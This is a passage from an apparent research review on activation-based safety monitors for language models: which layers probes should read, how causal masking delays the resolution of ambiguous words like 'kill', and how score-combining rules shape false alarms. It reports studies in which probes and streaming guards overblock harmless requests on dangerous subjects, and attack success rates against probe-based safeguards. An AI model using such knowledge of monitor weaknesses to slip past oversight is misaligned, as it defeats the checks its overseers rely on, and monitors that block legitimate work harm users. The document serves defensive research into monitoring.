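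Several measurements fit the idea of a race. Later tokens paid most attention to the ambiguous word in the middle layers. By about layer 20, the logit lens could distinguish questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. When the researchers blocked attention to the helpful sentence, accuracy fell only if they did so in the first half of the layers, so a meaning that settled after that had little influence on the answer. They also copied the activation at "bank" from a later layer back into an earlier one. This improved accuracy far more than random changes did, even when they held the copied vector fixed through the layers in between. The later layers evidently contained a better reading of "bank" that formed too late to be used.

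To track the meaning across layers, the researchers inserted activations from successive layers into a prompt that asked the model to describe them. When irrelevant sentences were added, the descriptions first gave the right meaning at a later layer. But the score counted a word as settled from the first layer that produced the right description, whatever later layers produced. The score could therefore only rise, so it can't show a wrong meaning appearing and then fading. The study does show that meanings separate slowly, and it identifies a way for errors to spread.

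For a monitor, the spread to later tokens matters more than the delay. A late-layer probe could find the riverside meaning at "bank" while the tokens after it still carry the wrong, financial one. With a dangerous word like "kill", the wrong meaning would persist in the same way, so a probe that didn't fire at the word could still fire several tokens later.

### Which layers work best in monitors

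Experiments on monitors compare layers by how well a monitor can detect its target there, usually harmful requests, and not by how well the layers resolve ambiguity. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) compares single layers, though its monitor looks for reasoning errors. Across 200 answers from a 32-layer model, it measured how well a change in the activations at each layer predicted a wrong final answer. Layers 8 to 18 did much better than early and late ones. The AUROC was highest at layer 14, at 0.718, but was 0.652 at layer 16. With only 200 answers, the difference between two such close layers may be partly chance, so the broad middle range is more informative than the exact peak.

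Using every layer can work better than picking one. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 for *Constitutional Classifiers++* and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the model's safeguards on weapons. They set each threshold so the probe would refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the probe that used every layer. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

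An all-layer probe has separate weights for each layer, so it can combine signals from different depths and give an early layer a negative weight. Suppose "kill" appears in a threat and in a computing text where a clue to its harmless meaning comes before the word. In an early layer, the violent meaning has a strength of 3 in both texts. In a late layer, its strength is still 3 in the threat but only 0.5 in the computing text. A probe on the early layer gives both texts the same score. A probe that subtracts half the early strength from the late strength gives 1.5 for the threat and −1 for the computing text. Training will produce weights like these only if the data contain enough harmless uses of such words.

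He and colleagues also used all layers, but compared the residual stream, which most earlier probes use, with the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The table shows by how many percentage points the better of those two outputs beat the residual stream on the AUROC variant that emphasises low false positive rates.

| Model | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention, by 1.5 | MLP, by 12 |
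| Qwen3-8B | MLP, by 3.6 | MLP, by 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attention, by 2.4 | MLP, by 10.9 |

The chemical results are convincing, but the biological ones are less so because repeated training runs in the same study often varied by one to three points. Neither attention nor the MLP won every time. On biological weapons with Llama, attention beat the residual stream by 1.5 points, while the MLP was about two points worse than the residual stream. A developer would have to test both for each model and topic.

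It's unclear why the residual stream does worse, since it contains everything that attention and the MLPs produce. A linear probe on all layers can subtract one layer's residual stream from the next to get the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, but it can't separate the two. The probe may also be harder to train, because each layer's residual stream repeats most of what the previous one contained.

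The vector for an ambiguous word such as "kill" enters the residual stream at the start and stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention outputs combine information from the text so far, including the word itself, so context may make up a larger share of them than of the residual stream. A probe on attention outputs might therefore rely less on the word's form, but nobody seems to have tested this.

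Neither experiment tests ambiguous words separately. Both score whole exchanges about weapons, which average about 3,000 tokens in He and colleagues' data, so one misread word could easily have little effect on the result. Both also combine scores over several tokens, which hides short peaks. A probe can also do better at a fixed false positive rate by scoring harmful exchanges higher, without improving on harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their all-layer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, even though it was about as good at stopping attacks as the better of those classifiers. It could also flag harmless questions about killing computer processes more often.

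### What to expect at each depth

Connecting the studies of meaning to the studies of monitors requires inference. The table covers sentences in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word, as in "My laptop has a virus". These are the only sentences in which further layers can settle the meaning at the word itself.

| Layers the probe reads | Likely result for an ambiguous word | Main reason |
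|---|---|---|
| Early | Often fires on the dangerous meaning | Context has had little effect, and the word's form and usual meaning dominate |
| Middle | Fires less often, but may catch a meaning that later layers would correct | Context is taking effect, but idioms and negation show that corrections can come late |
| Late | Fires least on a meaning that context has ruled out, but may respond to predicted words | The model has done most of its work on the word and is preparing the next one |
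| All | Can do at least as well as the best single layer, if trained on such cases | The probe can weigh early signals against late ones |

The evidence against monitoring only early layers is fairly strong. The idiom study found the wrong meaning in early layers, and Minegishi and colleagues found that the strongest feature differed between two meanings more often in deeper layers. Word form still influences later layers, though. In Ait Hou and Hwa's measurements, sharing a word mattered more than sharing a meaning even at the last layer of every model.

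The choice between middle and late layers is much less clear. Late layers have had more opportunity to correct a wrong reading, but they also lean towards predicting the next word. After "How do I kill a", a late-layer probe might respond to "person" as a likely next word and raise a false alarm, even if the user goes on to write "process". Middle layers do less of this prediction, and the monitor for reasoning errors worked best there. Since the best depth also varies between models, a developer who can monitor only one layer should compare several on harmless sentences with an early clue, using the threshold the monitor will use in practice.

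An all-layer probe is the better default, because it had the best results against real attacks and adds little computation. But its training data must include harmless uses of ambiguous words, so that it learns how to discount the early layers. No choice of layers will help at "kill" in "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", because the causal mask prevents the model from using the later words that clarify the meaning.

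## When the clarifying words come later

A person who hears "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" can reinterpret "kill" on hearing "process". A model can't revise its activations at "kill" this way, because the causal mask prevents later words from affecting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers can therefore store the vectors that later tokens read from earlier ones instead of recomputing them for every new token.

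If the activations at "kill" carry the violent meaning, they carry it for the rest of the conversation. Later tokens can outweigh that meaning by carrying the computing one, but they can't remove it from the activations at "kill".

Models that read in both directions are more like the human listener. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) gave sentences to one such model, RoBERTa, a word at a time. After each word, they ran the model again and measured how far the vectors for earlier tokens had moved, a distance that would be zero in a model with a causal mask. In garden-path sentences, the movement was unusual around the word that ruled out the first reading.

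### How later words use an ambiguous one

Later tokens draw on an ambiguous word through attention, which consists of many parallel units called heads. From each token's activation, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of a later token t with the key of an earlier token s to get a weight α between 0 and 1. The earlier token then contributes

c = α(t, s) × v(s)

The value v(s) depends only on the text up to s, so the later token affects only the weight. Suppose one head's value for "key" represents a metal object and another's represents a means to an end. If "door" gives "key" weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in these heads, and "possibilities" gives it 0.1 and 0.6, then "door" receives mostly the metal-object meaning and "possibilities" receives mostly the other.

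Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, studied this process in Google's Gemma models. They had another model write 4,090 pairs of sentences, which people checked. The sentences in each pair open with the same words, including an ambiguous one, but one sentence goes on to support its literal meaning and the other its metaphorical meaning. For example, after a "loud and sudden bang", either fireworks light up the sky or a new business becomes an overnight success.

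The activations at the ambiguous word had a cosine similarity of about 1 between the two sentences at every layer. The causal mask guarantees this, so the result only confirms that the method works. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues switched off the mask for the ambiguous word, so that its activations could include information from the whole sentence. The activations then differed clearly, most in roughly layers 11 to 22. They conclude that the model can separate the meanings at the ambiguous word and that only the mask prevents this.

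That conclusion needs some caution. *Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) reports that simply removing the mask from a trained model fails, because the resulting attention patterns are unlike any the model saw in training. Changing the ending would also change the activation somewhat, even if both endings supported the literal meaning. Comparing two literal endings would show how much of the difference comes from meaning.

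Zeng and colleagues next measured what the ambiguous word contributed to the later tokens, averaging the contributions c over all heads in a layer and all tokens in the ending. The contributions differed most between literal and metaphorical endings in layers 10 to 22. Again, they would differ somewhat between any two endings.

Their last experiment is more convincing. They took a vector pointing from the ambiguous word's literal meaning to its metaphorical one, and either added it to the word's activation in a middle layer or subtracted it. After "This is the key", subtracting the vector led the model to write about an old filing cabinet, and adding it led to "moving forward with confidence". Across the dataset, stronger interventions produced more continuations of the intended kind. The meaning stored at the ambiguous word therefore does affect later text. But the experiment put that meaning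 there artificially, so it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it.

### Discarded readings that stay in use

Before the clarifying word appears, a model can represent two readings at once. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested this with openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". The bill may be what the politician signed, or may start a new clause, as in "the bill was...". They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that affected which reading Pythia-70m, a very small model, preferred.

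Some of the features detected grammatical objects, which fit the first reading, and others detected subjects, which fit the second. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the same text. Turning the subject features up and the object features off, with a matching change to features for clause endings, reversed the model's preference. Changing random features had no effect. But the selected features don't fully explain the model's preference. On a measure where 1 means they reproduce the full model's preference, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another.

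Hanna and Mueller then asked the larger Gemma-2-2B questions about complete sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". It answered 71 per cent correctly for one sentence type and 83 per cent for the other. But the features behind these answers, many of which simply favoured "yes" or "no", overlapped by at most 0.2 per cent with those that had distinguished the readings.

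This could suggest that the wrong reading no longer matters once the sentence is over. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found that it still affects what models write next. The study covered 24 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters and used sentences like these:

| | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb that can take an object** | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
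| **Verb that can't** | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Only the sentence at the top left leads the reader to take "the deer" as the object of the verb. After each sentence, Ding measured how strongly the model preferred "While the nurse washed the baby," to "While the nurse washed, the baby". The first version makes the baby the object of "washed". The lasting effect of the misreading is

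A = (hunted − slept, without a comma) − (hunted − slept, with a comma)

The subtraction removes the separate effects of the verb and the comma. Averaged over 22 models, A was 0.72 on a natural logarithmic scale, which roughly doubles the odds of the first version. This was 76 per cent of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. People show a similar tendency. In an experiment by van Gompel and colleagues that Ding cites, participants completed 33.6 per cent of fragments with an object after garden-path sentences and 29.1 per cent after the same sentences with a comma.

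Ding then used activation patching in nine models to find where the effect came from. The effect fell by about 63 per cent, and nearly disappeared in the two largest models, when the activations at "the deer" were replaced with those from the version of the sentence that has a comma. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" did not reduce it. When processing later text, the models were therefore still using the discarded structure from the words where they had first built it. The activations at "ran into the woods" instead prepared the models for the correct structure in later sentences, so the wrong reading and its correction were both present, at different tokens.

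Ding's results are compatible with Hanna and Mueller's because the two studies used different tasks. Ding also asked models questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" Sentences that led to more wrong answers did not affect later writing more. A model can thus answer correctly while its activations still hold a wrong reading that affects other tasks.

An explicit correction doesn't remove the old information either. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of the models, the first statement raised the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by a factor of about 2 to 10, compared with a text in which a dinner, not the meeting, was on Thursday. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports a similar problem with variables that a text repeatedly reassigns. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 gave an old value of the right variable. So explaining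 that "kill" was meant in the computing sense might not stop the violent meaning from influencing later activations.

These experiments concern sentence structure and facts, so it is uncertain whether discarded word meanings last as long. It is also unclear how soon the correct meaning appears. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models gather the relevant information about a situation at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating it word by word. If the same holds for word meanings, a monitor may have to wait for more than one clarifying word.

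### Meanings carried over from earlier text

Earlier text can also change which meaning a model chooses the next time a word appears. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot, with a version of the word-meaning priming task. The models first read 44 sentences, including the one about a "post" or a "job" at an accountancy firm, then gave associations for single words such as "post". Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, compared Llama-3.1-70B with people. The table shows how often the answers fitted the meaning from the earlier sentence.

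| | No earlier sentence | Sentence with a synonym ("job") | Sentence with the word ("post") |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 2023 | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Vicuna | 15% | 19% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | not given | 38% | 52% |
| People | not given | 18% | 20% |

The synonym column shows how much of the effect comes from the topic alone. The word itself added 14 percentage points for Llama but only 2 for people. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the model received the sentence and the test word in one prompt, while people saw them on separate pages. Other experiments have found larger effects in people. All three models are also old.

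More recent studies find carry-over even without a repeated word. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They counted how often a model's answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than its answer to the second sentence alone. In every model, this happened more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. In four of the nine, the effect was larger when the two sentences were about different people. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word to keep out of their writing. The word never appeared, but the topics and images in their stories revealed it in up to 79 per cent of cases. Short jokes showed no such effect.

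This could make a monitor's false alarms more or less likely. An earlier conversation about hunting might strengthen the violent meaning of "kill" in a later computing question, while an hour of Linux support would probably weaken it. A short question at the start of a conversation may be the hardest case because no technical context comes before it. However, these studies measured what models wrote, not how probes scored their activations.

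### The same command in two orders

A computer user might write "In the terminal, kill the child process" or "Kill the child process in the terminal". The two commands mean the same, but a monitor that scores each token as it arrives reads "terminal" before "kill the child" in the first and after it in the second. At each token, the monitor can at best estimate how often texts with the same opening turn out to be harmful. The shares in the table are invented.

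| Text so far | What it could be about | Share that turn out harmful |
|---|---|---|
| In the terminal, | A computer or an airport | 0.01 |
| In the terminal, kill | Probably a computer | 0.03 |
| In the terminal, kill the child | Probably a computer | 0.05 |
| In the terminal, kill the child process | A computer | 0.001 |
| Kill | Almost anything | 0.10 |
| Kill the child | A program or a person | 0.30 |
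| Kill the child process | A computer | 0.002 |
| Kill the child process in the terminal | A computer | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor raises a false alarm at "child" in the second order and none in the first. A better probe can't fix this, because any probe would give the same score at that word to a real threat that begins "Kill the child". In the first order, the activations at "kill" can reflect "terminal", to a degree that depends on the layer.

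A monitor reading a user's question can wait for the last word before it decides, because the question is complete before the model replies. Waiting adds the low scores at "process" and "terminal" but leaves the high score at "child" unchanged. A monitor reading the model's answer as it is written has to decide before the later words exist or hold back the text until they appear.

Streaming guards, which are separate models that check another model's answer as it is written, face the same problem. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that blocks a text at "how to overdose" when the text is about preventing overdoses. When the paper's system finds a suspicious token, it predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the result and judges again. It blocks the text only if both judgements are unfavourable. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests,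 it wrongly blocked 7.2 per cent on average, compared with 28.7 per cent without the second judgement. The share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 per cent.

The prediction relies on the same words as the first judgement, so it adds no information about what the text will say next. The improvement probably comes from reading those words more carefully. Many streaming guards may therefore make mistakes they could have avoided using the text they already had.

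An early alarm isn't always a mistake, though. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that two guards trained on labels for individual tokens tended to intervene before the first unsafe word, and attributes this partly to an overreaction to keywords. But the test used answers that did become unsafe, so the early alarms may have been correct predictions. Answers that start the same way but stay harmless would be a better test, and the benchmark in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) includes such cases.

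### Reading the text twice

When the question is complete, repeating it can give the ambiguous word its later context. Ewais and colleagues use the example "Paris released a new album", where the words showing that "Paris" is a person come after the name. They give the model the sentence twice in a row and classify only the tokens in the second copy. The second "Paris" comes after the first copy's "album", so its activations can reflect the whole sentence even with the causal mask in place.

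*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested this idea on sentences that began identically and ended differently. The activations for the shared beginning were identical when the model read each sentence once, but when the sentence was repeated, the activations for that beginning in the second copy differed according to the ending. Ewais and colleagues' repetition method beat the previous best system for recognising names by 7.9 points on a standard accuracy score, but they also trained small additions to the model and supplied definitions of each category, so repetition alone may not explain the gain.

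A monitor could score the second copy of "Kill the child process in the terminal" in the same way. This would at least double the amount of text to process, and developers would have to train the probe on second copies. It also wouldn't guarantee the right meaning, because the second "kill" can still draw on the first one, whose activations remain unchanged. Repeating the text can't help while the model is still writing a sentence, because the second copy can contain only the words written so far.

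## How often monitors misfire on harmless text

Because of the causal mask, a monitor can score "kill" as violent before later words show that it isn't. Most researchers have measured how often monitors misfire on a certain kind of harmless text without tracing each alarm to its cause, so their results don't directly show how many false alarms arise this way. The results still help to separate the causes, because some of the texts contain a single alarming word and others discuss a dangerous subject throughout.

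### One alarming word

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe for high-stakes conversations on difficult prompts they wrote by hand. In one, someone has used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asks whether this was "extremely wrong". The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency".

In an online summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues call this a "signal word" false positive. They had tried to guard against words such as "emergency" by filtering the training texts, but the probe evidently still relied on such words.

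The error could come from a briefly activated wrong meaning. Up to the word "emergency", the text could be about a real emergency, and only the next word, "exit", shows that it is about a door. But the probe could also be responding to the form of the word "emergency", or to the fact that emergency exits are for dangerous situations, which is part of the final meaning. Deleting the word can't separate these explanations, and it also makes the question less serious, since using an ordinary exit breaks no rule. McKenzie and colleagues report only the classification of the whole prompt, so we don't know whether the score peaked at "emergency" and fell at "exit".

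An alarming word doesn't always decide the result. In another example, "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. The researchers chose prompts to expose weaknesses, so these cases show that the error happens but not how often.

He and colleagues tested alarming words more systematically. They paired about 64 terms associated with biological weapons, such as the names of toxins, with 12 harmless settings, including crossword clues, translations, typo corrections and questions about word origins. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one prompt for each combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how suspicious each prompt looked from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only the 448 of roughly 770 prompts rated 1, the least suspicious.

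Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests. He and colleagues don't report false positive rates for them, so it is unclear how many would have triggered an alarm.

One proposed cause of these false alarms is the way probes combine token scores. In one common training method, each stretch of text gets a weight in proportion to e^z, where z is its average score. If one stretch has a score of 4 and 99 others have a score of −4, that one gets 97 per cent of the weight. A probe trained this way can do well on harmful texts by finding one telltale phrase in each. More harmless training examples from the same field don't seem to be enough to prevent false alarms, since earlier probes were trained on many such examples and still raised them.

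The way monitors combine token scores can't be the whole explanation, though. He and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to read the whole exchange and answer yes or no. This model doesn't combine token scores, but its AUROC fell by a similar amount on the 448 prompts. Relying on keywords seems to be a more general problem with classifiers, and some ways of combining scores may make it worse.

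In one of the prompts, a novelist asks for names for fictional diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". An existing probe flagged the prompt, but the new probe, which requires support from several stretches of text, did not. He and colleagues measure how serious such a peak in the score is by calculating the share of harmful exchanges that never score as high as the token that caused it. If that share were 30 per cent for "Neo-Ebola", a developer who raised the threshold just enough to let the novelist's question through would miss 30 per cent of harmful exchanges.

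However, "Ebola" is unambiguous, like most names of pathogens and toxins, so the test set measures how probes react to dangerous terms rather than to briefly activated wrong meanings.

### High scores at ordinary words

Some tokens score high although they have no dangerous meaning. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for one kind of harm. They ran five of the probes on 300 texts and listed the words with the highest scores. For employment scams, these included "website" (0.97), "stopped" (0.96) and "say" (0.94). For weapons, "the" scored higher (0.94) than "terrorism" (0.88).

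The activation at "the" also reflects the words before it, so a high score there could be a response to a violent context. Some of the texts probably had a violent context, since they came from a collection designed to test whether models produce toxic language. The probes were also poorly trained, with only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts for each kind of harm. Better probes should give high scores to harmless words less often. Still, a peak at "kill" is evidence of a violent meaning only if the same probe rarely peaks at words like "say".

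A probe can also depend on a single cue in the prompt. One developer trained a probe to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the developer deleted one tag marking the user as a free-tier customer. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length reduced it only to 0.88. The developer concluded that the probe was detecting the tag, not the model's belief.

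The test doesn't quite show that. The model's information about whether anyone was monitoring it came from the tag, so deleting the tag would also have removed the belief. Even a probe that detected the belief would then have dropped to 0.50. Rewording the tag while keeping its meaning would have been more informative. The "emergency" test has the same weakness, because deleting a word removes both its form and its meaning.

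### Harmless work on dangerous subjects

Most of the measured errors occur on texts that are about the dangerous subject throughout. He and colleagues give two examples on which most of their probes failed, both about a game like *Plague Inc.*, where the player tries to infect the world with a disease. A player who asks how to make a virus spread faster does mean a virus, but the request is harmless because the virus exists only in the game.

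He and colleagues found that even their new probe did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the scores can stay high for long stretches, as they might if someone were planning an attack.

Their chemistry tests show how much the subject of the harmless text matters. They compared one set of harmful exchanges about chemical weapons with several sets of harmless texts. Two came from the same collection of real chatbot conversations, one containing chemistry questions and the other a random sample on other subjects. A third consisted of exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics. The table shows how well an existing probe separated each set from the harmful exchanges, measured by the AUROC variant that emphasises low false positive rates. Perfect separation gives 100 on this scale, and random scoring gives about 2.

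| Model | Random harmless conversations | Harmless chemistry conversations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 | 63.9 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 61.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.7 | 72.4 | 97.3 |

Every column uses the same harmful exchanges, so the differences must come from the harmless texts. Chemistry conversations were much harder to tell from attacks than other conversations were, and the new probe showed a similar gap. But the exam questions, which are also about science, were the easiest to tell from attacks. A shared subject therefore seems to cause the most confusion when the harmless text also looks like a request for help.

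### The Entanglement Wall

Schwarz tested this combination directly in *The Entanglement Wall*, using 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same subject and a similar form, but only one is harmful. For example, one person might want to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and the other to analyse it after an attack on their own company. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz checked and labelled every pair.

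The study covered five checkpoints, which are particular saved versions of models. For each one, Schwarz built a simple probe from 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. The probe reads one layer and keeps the highest value that each component of the activation reaches at any token:

zᵢ = max over tokens t of hᵢ(t)

s = v·z

Here hᵢ(t) is component i of the activation at token t, and v is the unit vector pointing from the average z of the harmless requests to the average z of the harmful ones. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95 per cent of another 100 harmful requests would score above it, and then left it unchanged.

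On a broad test of 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the probes separated the two groups almost perfectly. The table compares this with the results for the main set of 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
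| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes blocked 68.6 to 98.6 per cent of the harmless requests. In the other 380 pairs, which Schwarz divided into three sets, the rate ranged from 46.5 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and set.

The probes detected some of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, scoring the harmful one higher in 83 to 93 per cent of the 70 pairs. But scores also vary by topic. Suppose a request to write malware scores 12 and a request to analyse it scores 10, while a request to forge a prescription scores 8 and a question about spotting forgeries scores 6. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to block the forgery request also blocks the request to analyse malware.

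Choosing thresholds on matched pairs helped only partly. Schwarz also tried other classifiers trained on the same broad data, which blocked at most 21 per cent of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones. Schwarz gives the name "Entanglement Wall" to this pattern, in which a probe ranks broad risks well but can't support good decisions within a subject. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance, and the evidence for the other two was mixed.

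The activations contain more information than these probes used. Linear probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. So the problem seems to lie mainly in the training data. A probe trained only on harmful requests and everyday instructions can separate them by subject alone, without learning what distinguishes an attacker from an analyst.

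The pairs are artificial, and no second person checked the labels. An AI judge agreed with 94 per cent of the labels, but found the two requests in a pair similar in form only 72 per cent of the time. A classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on the pairs, so the requests can largely be told apart by their wording. The blocking rates therefore can't predict how many real users a monitor would turn away. They do show that a monitor can get nearly perfect results on a broad test and still block most legitimate work on a dangerous subject.

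### Safe prompts with dangerous words

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) tests almost the opposite situation, with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?", where Python is a programming language. Besides words with two meanings, *IndicGuard* (2026) mentions figurative language and harmless targets, such as the weeds a farmer wants to get rid of.

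At the same thresholds that blocked most of the matched harmless requests, Schwarz's probes blocked almost none of these 250 prompts. They blocked 3 on Mistral 7B (1.2 per cent), 1 on Mistral Small, and none on Llama or either Qwen model. Schwarz doesn't give results by type of prompt, but for the models with no blocked prompts, we know that none with ambiguous words were blocked. With only 250 prompts, the true rate for similar prompts on those models could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

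This contrast suggests that sharing a subject with harmful requests causes many more false alarms than briefly activated wrong meanings do. Only one word in the Python question suggests violence, while almost every word in a request to analyse malware would also fit an attack. Schwarz's probes also keep the highest value of each component, so a violent meaning at "kill" stays in the combined activation even if it is gone by the next token. If brief meanings like this were a major cause of false alarms, we would expect these probes to block far more of XSTest.

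The first of several reasons for caution is how the probe combines tokens. It takes the maximum of each component across tokens before computing the score, so later words can offset an earlier peak. Suppose activations have two components, one for violence and one for computing, and v = (0.8, −0.6). If the activation is (3, 0) at "kill" and (0, 4) at "process", the highest token score is 2.4, at "kill". The component maximums are 3 and 4, so the combined score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A monitor that takes the maximum of the token scores could therefore raise an alarm where Schwarz's probe would not.

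The contrast also appears in classifiers that don't represent meanings. Schwarz trained one on the same broad data using only counts of words and word pairs. It blocked 46 of the 70 matched harmless requests but only 12 of the 250 XSTest prompts. A second classifier, based on short strings of letters, blocked 56 of the matched requests and 2 of the XSTest prompts. Neither can activate a violent meaning and then drop it. The XSTest prompts may therefore have passed because, taken as a whole, they don't look much like the harmful training requests. The low rates don't show that the models resolved the meaning of "kill", or that no wrong meaning was briefly active.

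Text length may also affect the score. The requests in the 70 main pairs have 20 to 38 words, several times as many as the Python question. Each component has more chances to reach a high value in a longer text, which could raise or lower the score depending on the direction v.

Another of Schwarz's monitors gave very different results. It reads activations while the model writes the start of its answer and compares them with stored examples of harmful and harmless content. With a fixed threshold of zero, it blocked 63 to 70 per cent of the XSTest prompts across three models, and 46 to 74 per cent of the matched harmless requests. Harmless questions containing dangerous words therefore set it off about as often as harmless requests about dangerous subjects. A better threshold might have reduced both rates, but the result shows that reading activations does not guarantee a low false alarm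 rate on XSTest.

Monitors that read text instead of activations provide a rough comparison. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its system wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. The model in *IndicGuard* refused none of the safe prompts but complied with about 41 per cent of XSTest's unsafe contrast prompts. A monitor can easily achieve a low false positive rate if it misses enough real harm. Schwarz's alternative classifiers also blocked none of the 250 safe prompts but missed a third or more of the harmful requests in the pairs.

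The XSTest results indicate that, with the probes Schwarz transferred from broad training data, harmless work on dangerous subjects causes many more false alarms than wrong meanings do. The results don't establish why. Wrong meanings may be rare, later words may outweigh them, or the probes may respond to other features of the text.

### What nobody seems to have measured

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how the monitor's score changes at the ambiguous word and the tokens after it. A limited literature search found no study that does this for a safety monitor. Several studies score individual tokens, but not in a way that distinguishes between the explanations.

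Chrabąszcz and colleagues come closest, with probes that estimate at each token how likely a harmful answer is. They line up their texts by how much of the prompt or reasoning the model has processed, so an average over many texts mixes ambiguous words with all the others. Their more stable curves also use the highest value each component has reached so far, so if a component rises at one word and falls at the next, the curves hide the fall. Curves based on single tokens would show the fall, but they are very noisy.

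He et al. plot scores for individual prompts, including the one about "Neo-Ebola". But each point is a moving average in which the newest token has a weight of only a tenth, so a one-token peak looks much smaller and fades slowly. Shah et al. colour each word by its score, but they rescale each text's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which means even a completely harmless text has a word with the maximum score.

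The search also found no XSTest results by prompt type for an activation monitor, and no breakdown of a deployed monitor's false alarms by cause. The share of false alarms in real use that comes from briefly activated wrong meanings is therefore unknown.

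## Combining scores over time

Whether a high score at "kill" becomes a false alarm depends partly on how the monitor combines scores across tokens. Averaging over many tokens suppresses short peaks, including real warnings that last only a few tokens.

### The main rules

Let z(t) be the probe's score at token t in a text of T tokens. The two simplest rules are

maximum = the largest of z(1), z(2), …, z(T)

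mean = [z(1) + z(2) + … + z(T)] / T

A sliding-window mean covers only the latest tokens. Cunningham and colleagues use a window of 16 in training:

m(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

An exponential moving average updates a single running value at each token:

e(t) = a·z(t) + (1 − a)·e(t−1)

With a weight a of 0.5, the newest token counts for half the total, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues switch to a moving average once the probe is in use because the monitor then has to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

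A moving average has no fixed length, but it is roughly equivalent to a window whose scores have the same average age. That age is (1 − a)/a tokens for a moving average with weight a and (N − 1)/2 for a window of N tokens, so the two match when a = 2/(N + 1). A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a window of 3 tokens, and a weight of 0.1 to a window of 19.

A monitor that runs during a conversation checks the combined score at every token and raises an alarm the first time it passes the threshold. In effect, it uses the highest value the combined score ever reaches. With a sliding-window mean, this gives the maximum of rolling means:

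r = the largest m(t) in the text

Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 tokens for this rule. Their probe learns how much each token in the window counts, so the mean is weighted.

He and colleagues train their probe on the K highest window means, with K = 8:

s = (sum of the K largest m(t)) / K

For harmless training texts, they add a penalty if the window means vary:

V = Σ p(t)·[m(t) − μ]² / Σ p(t)

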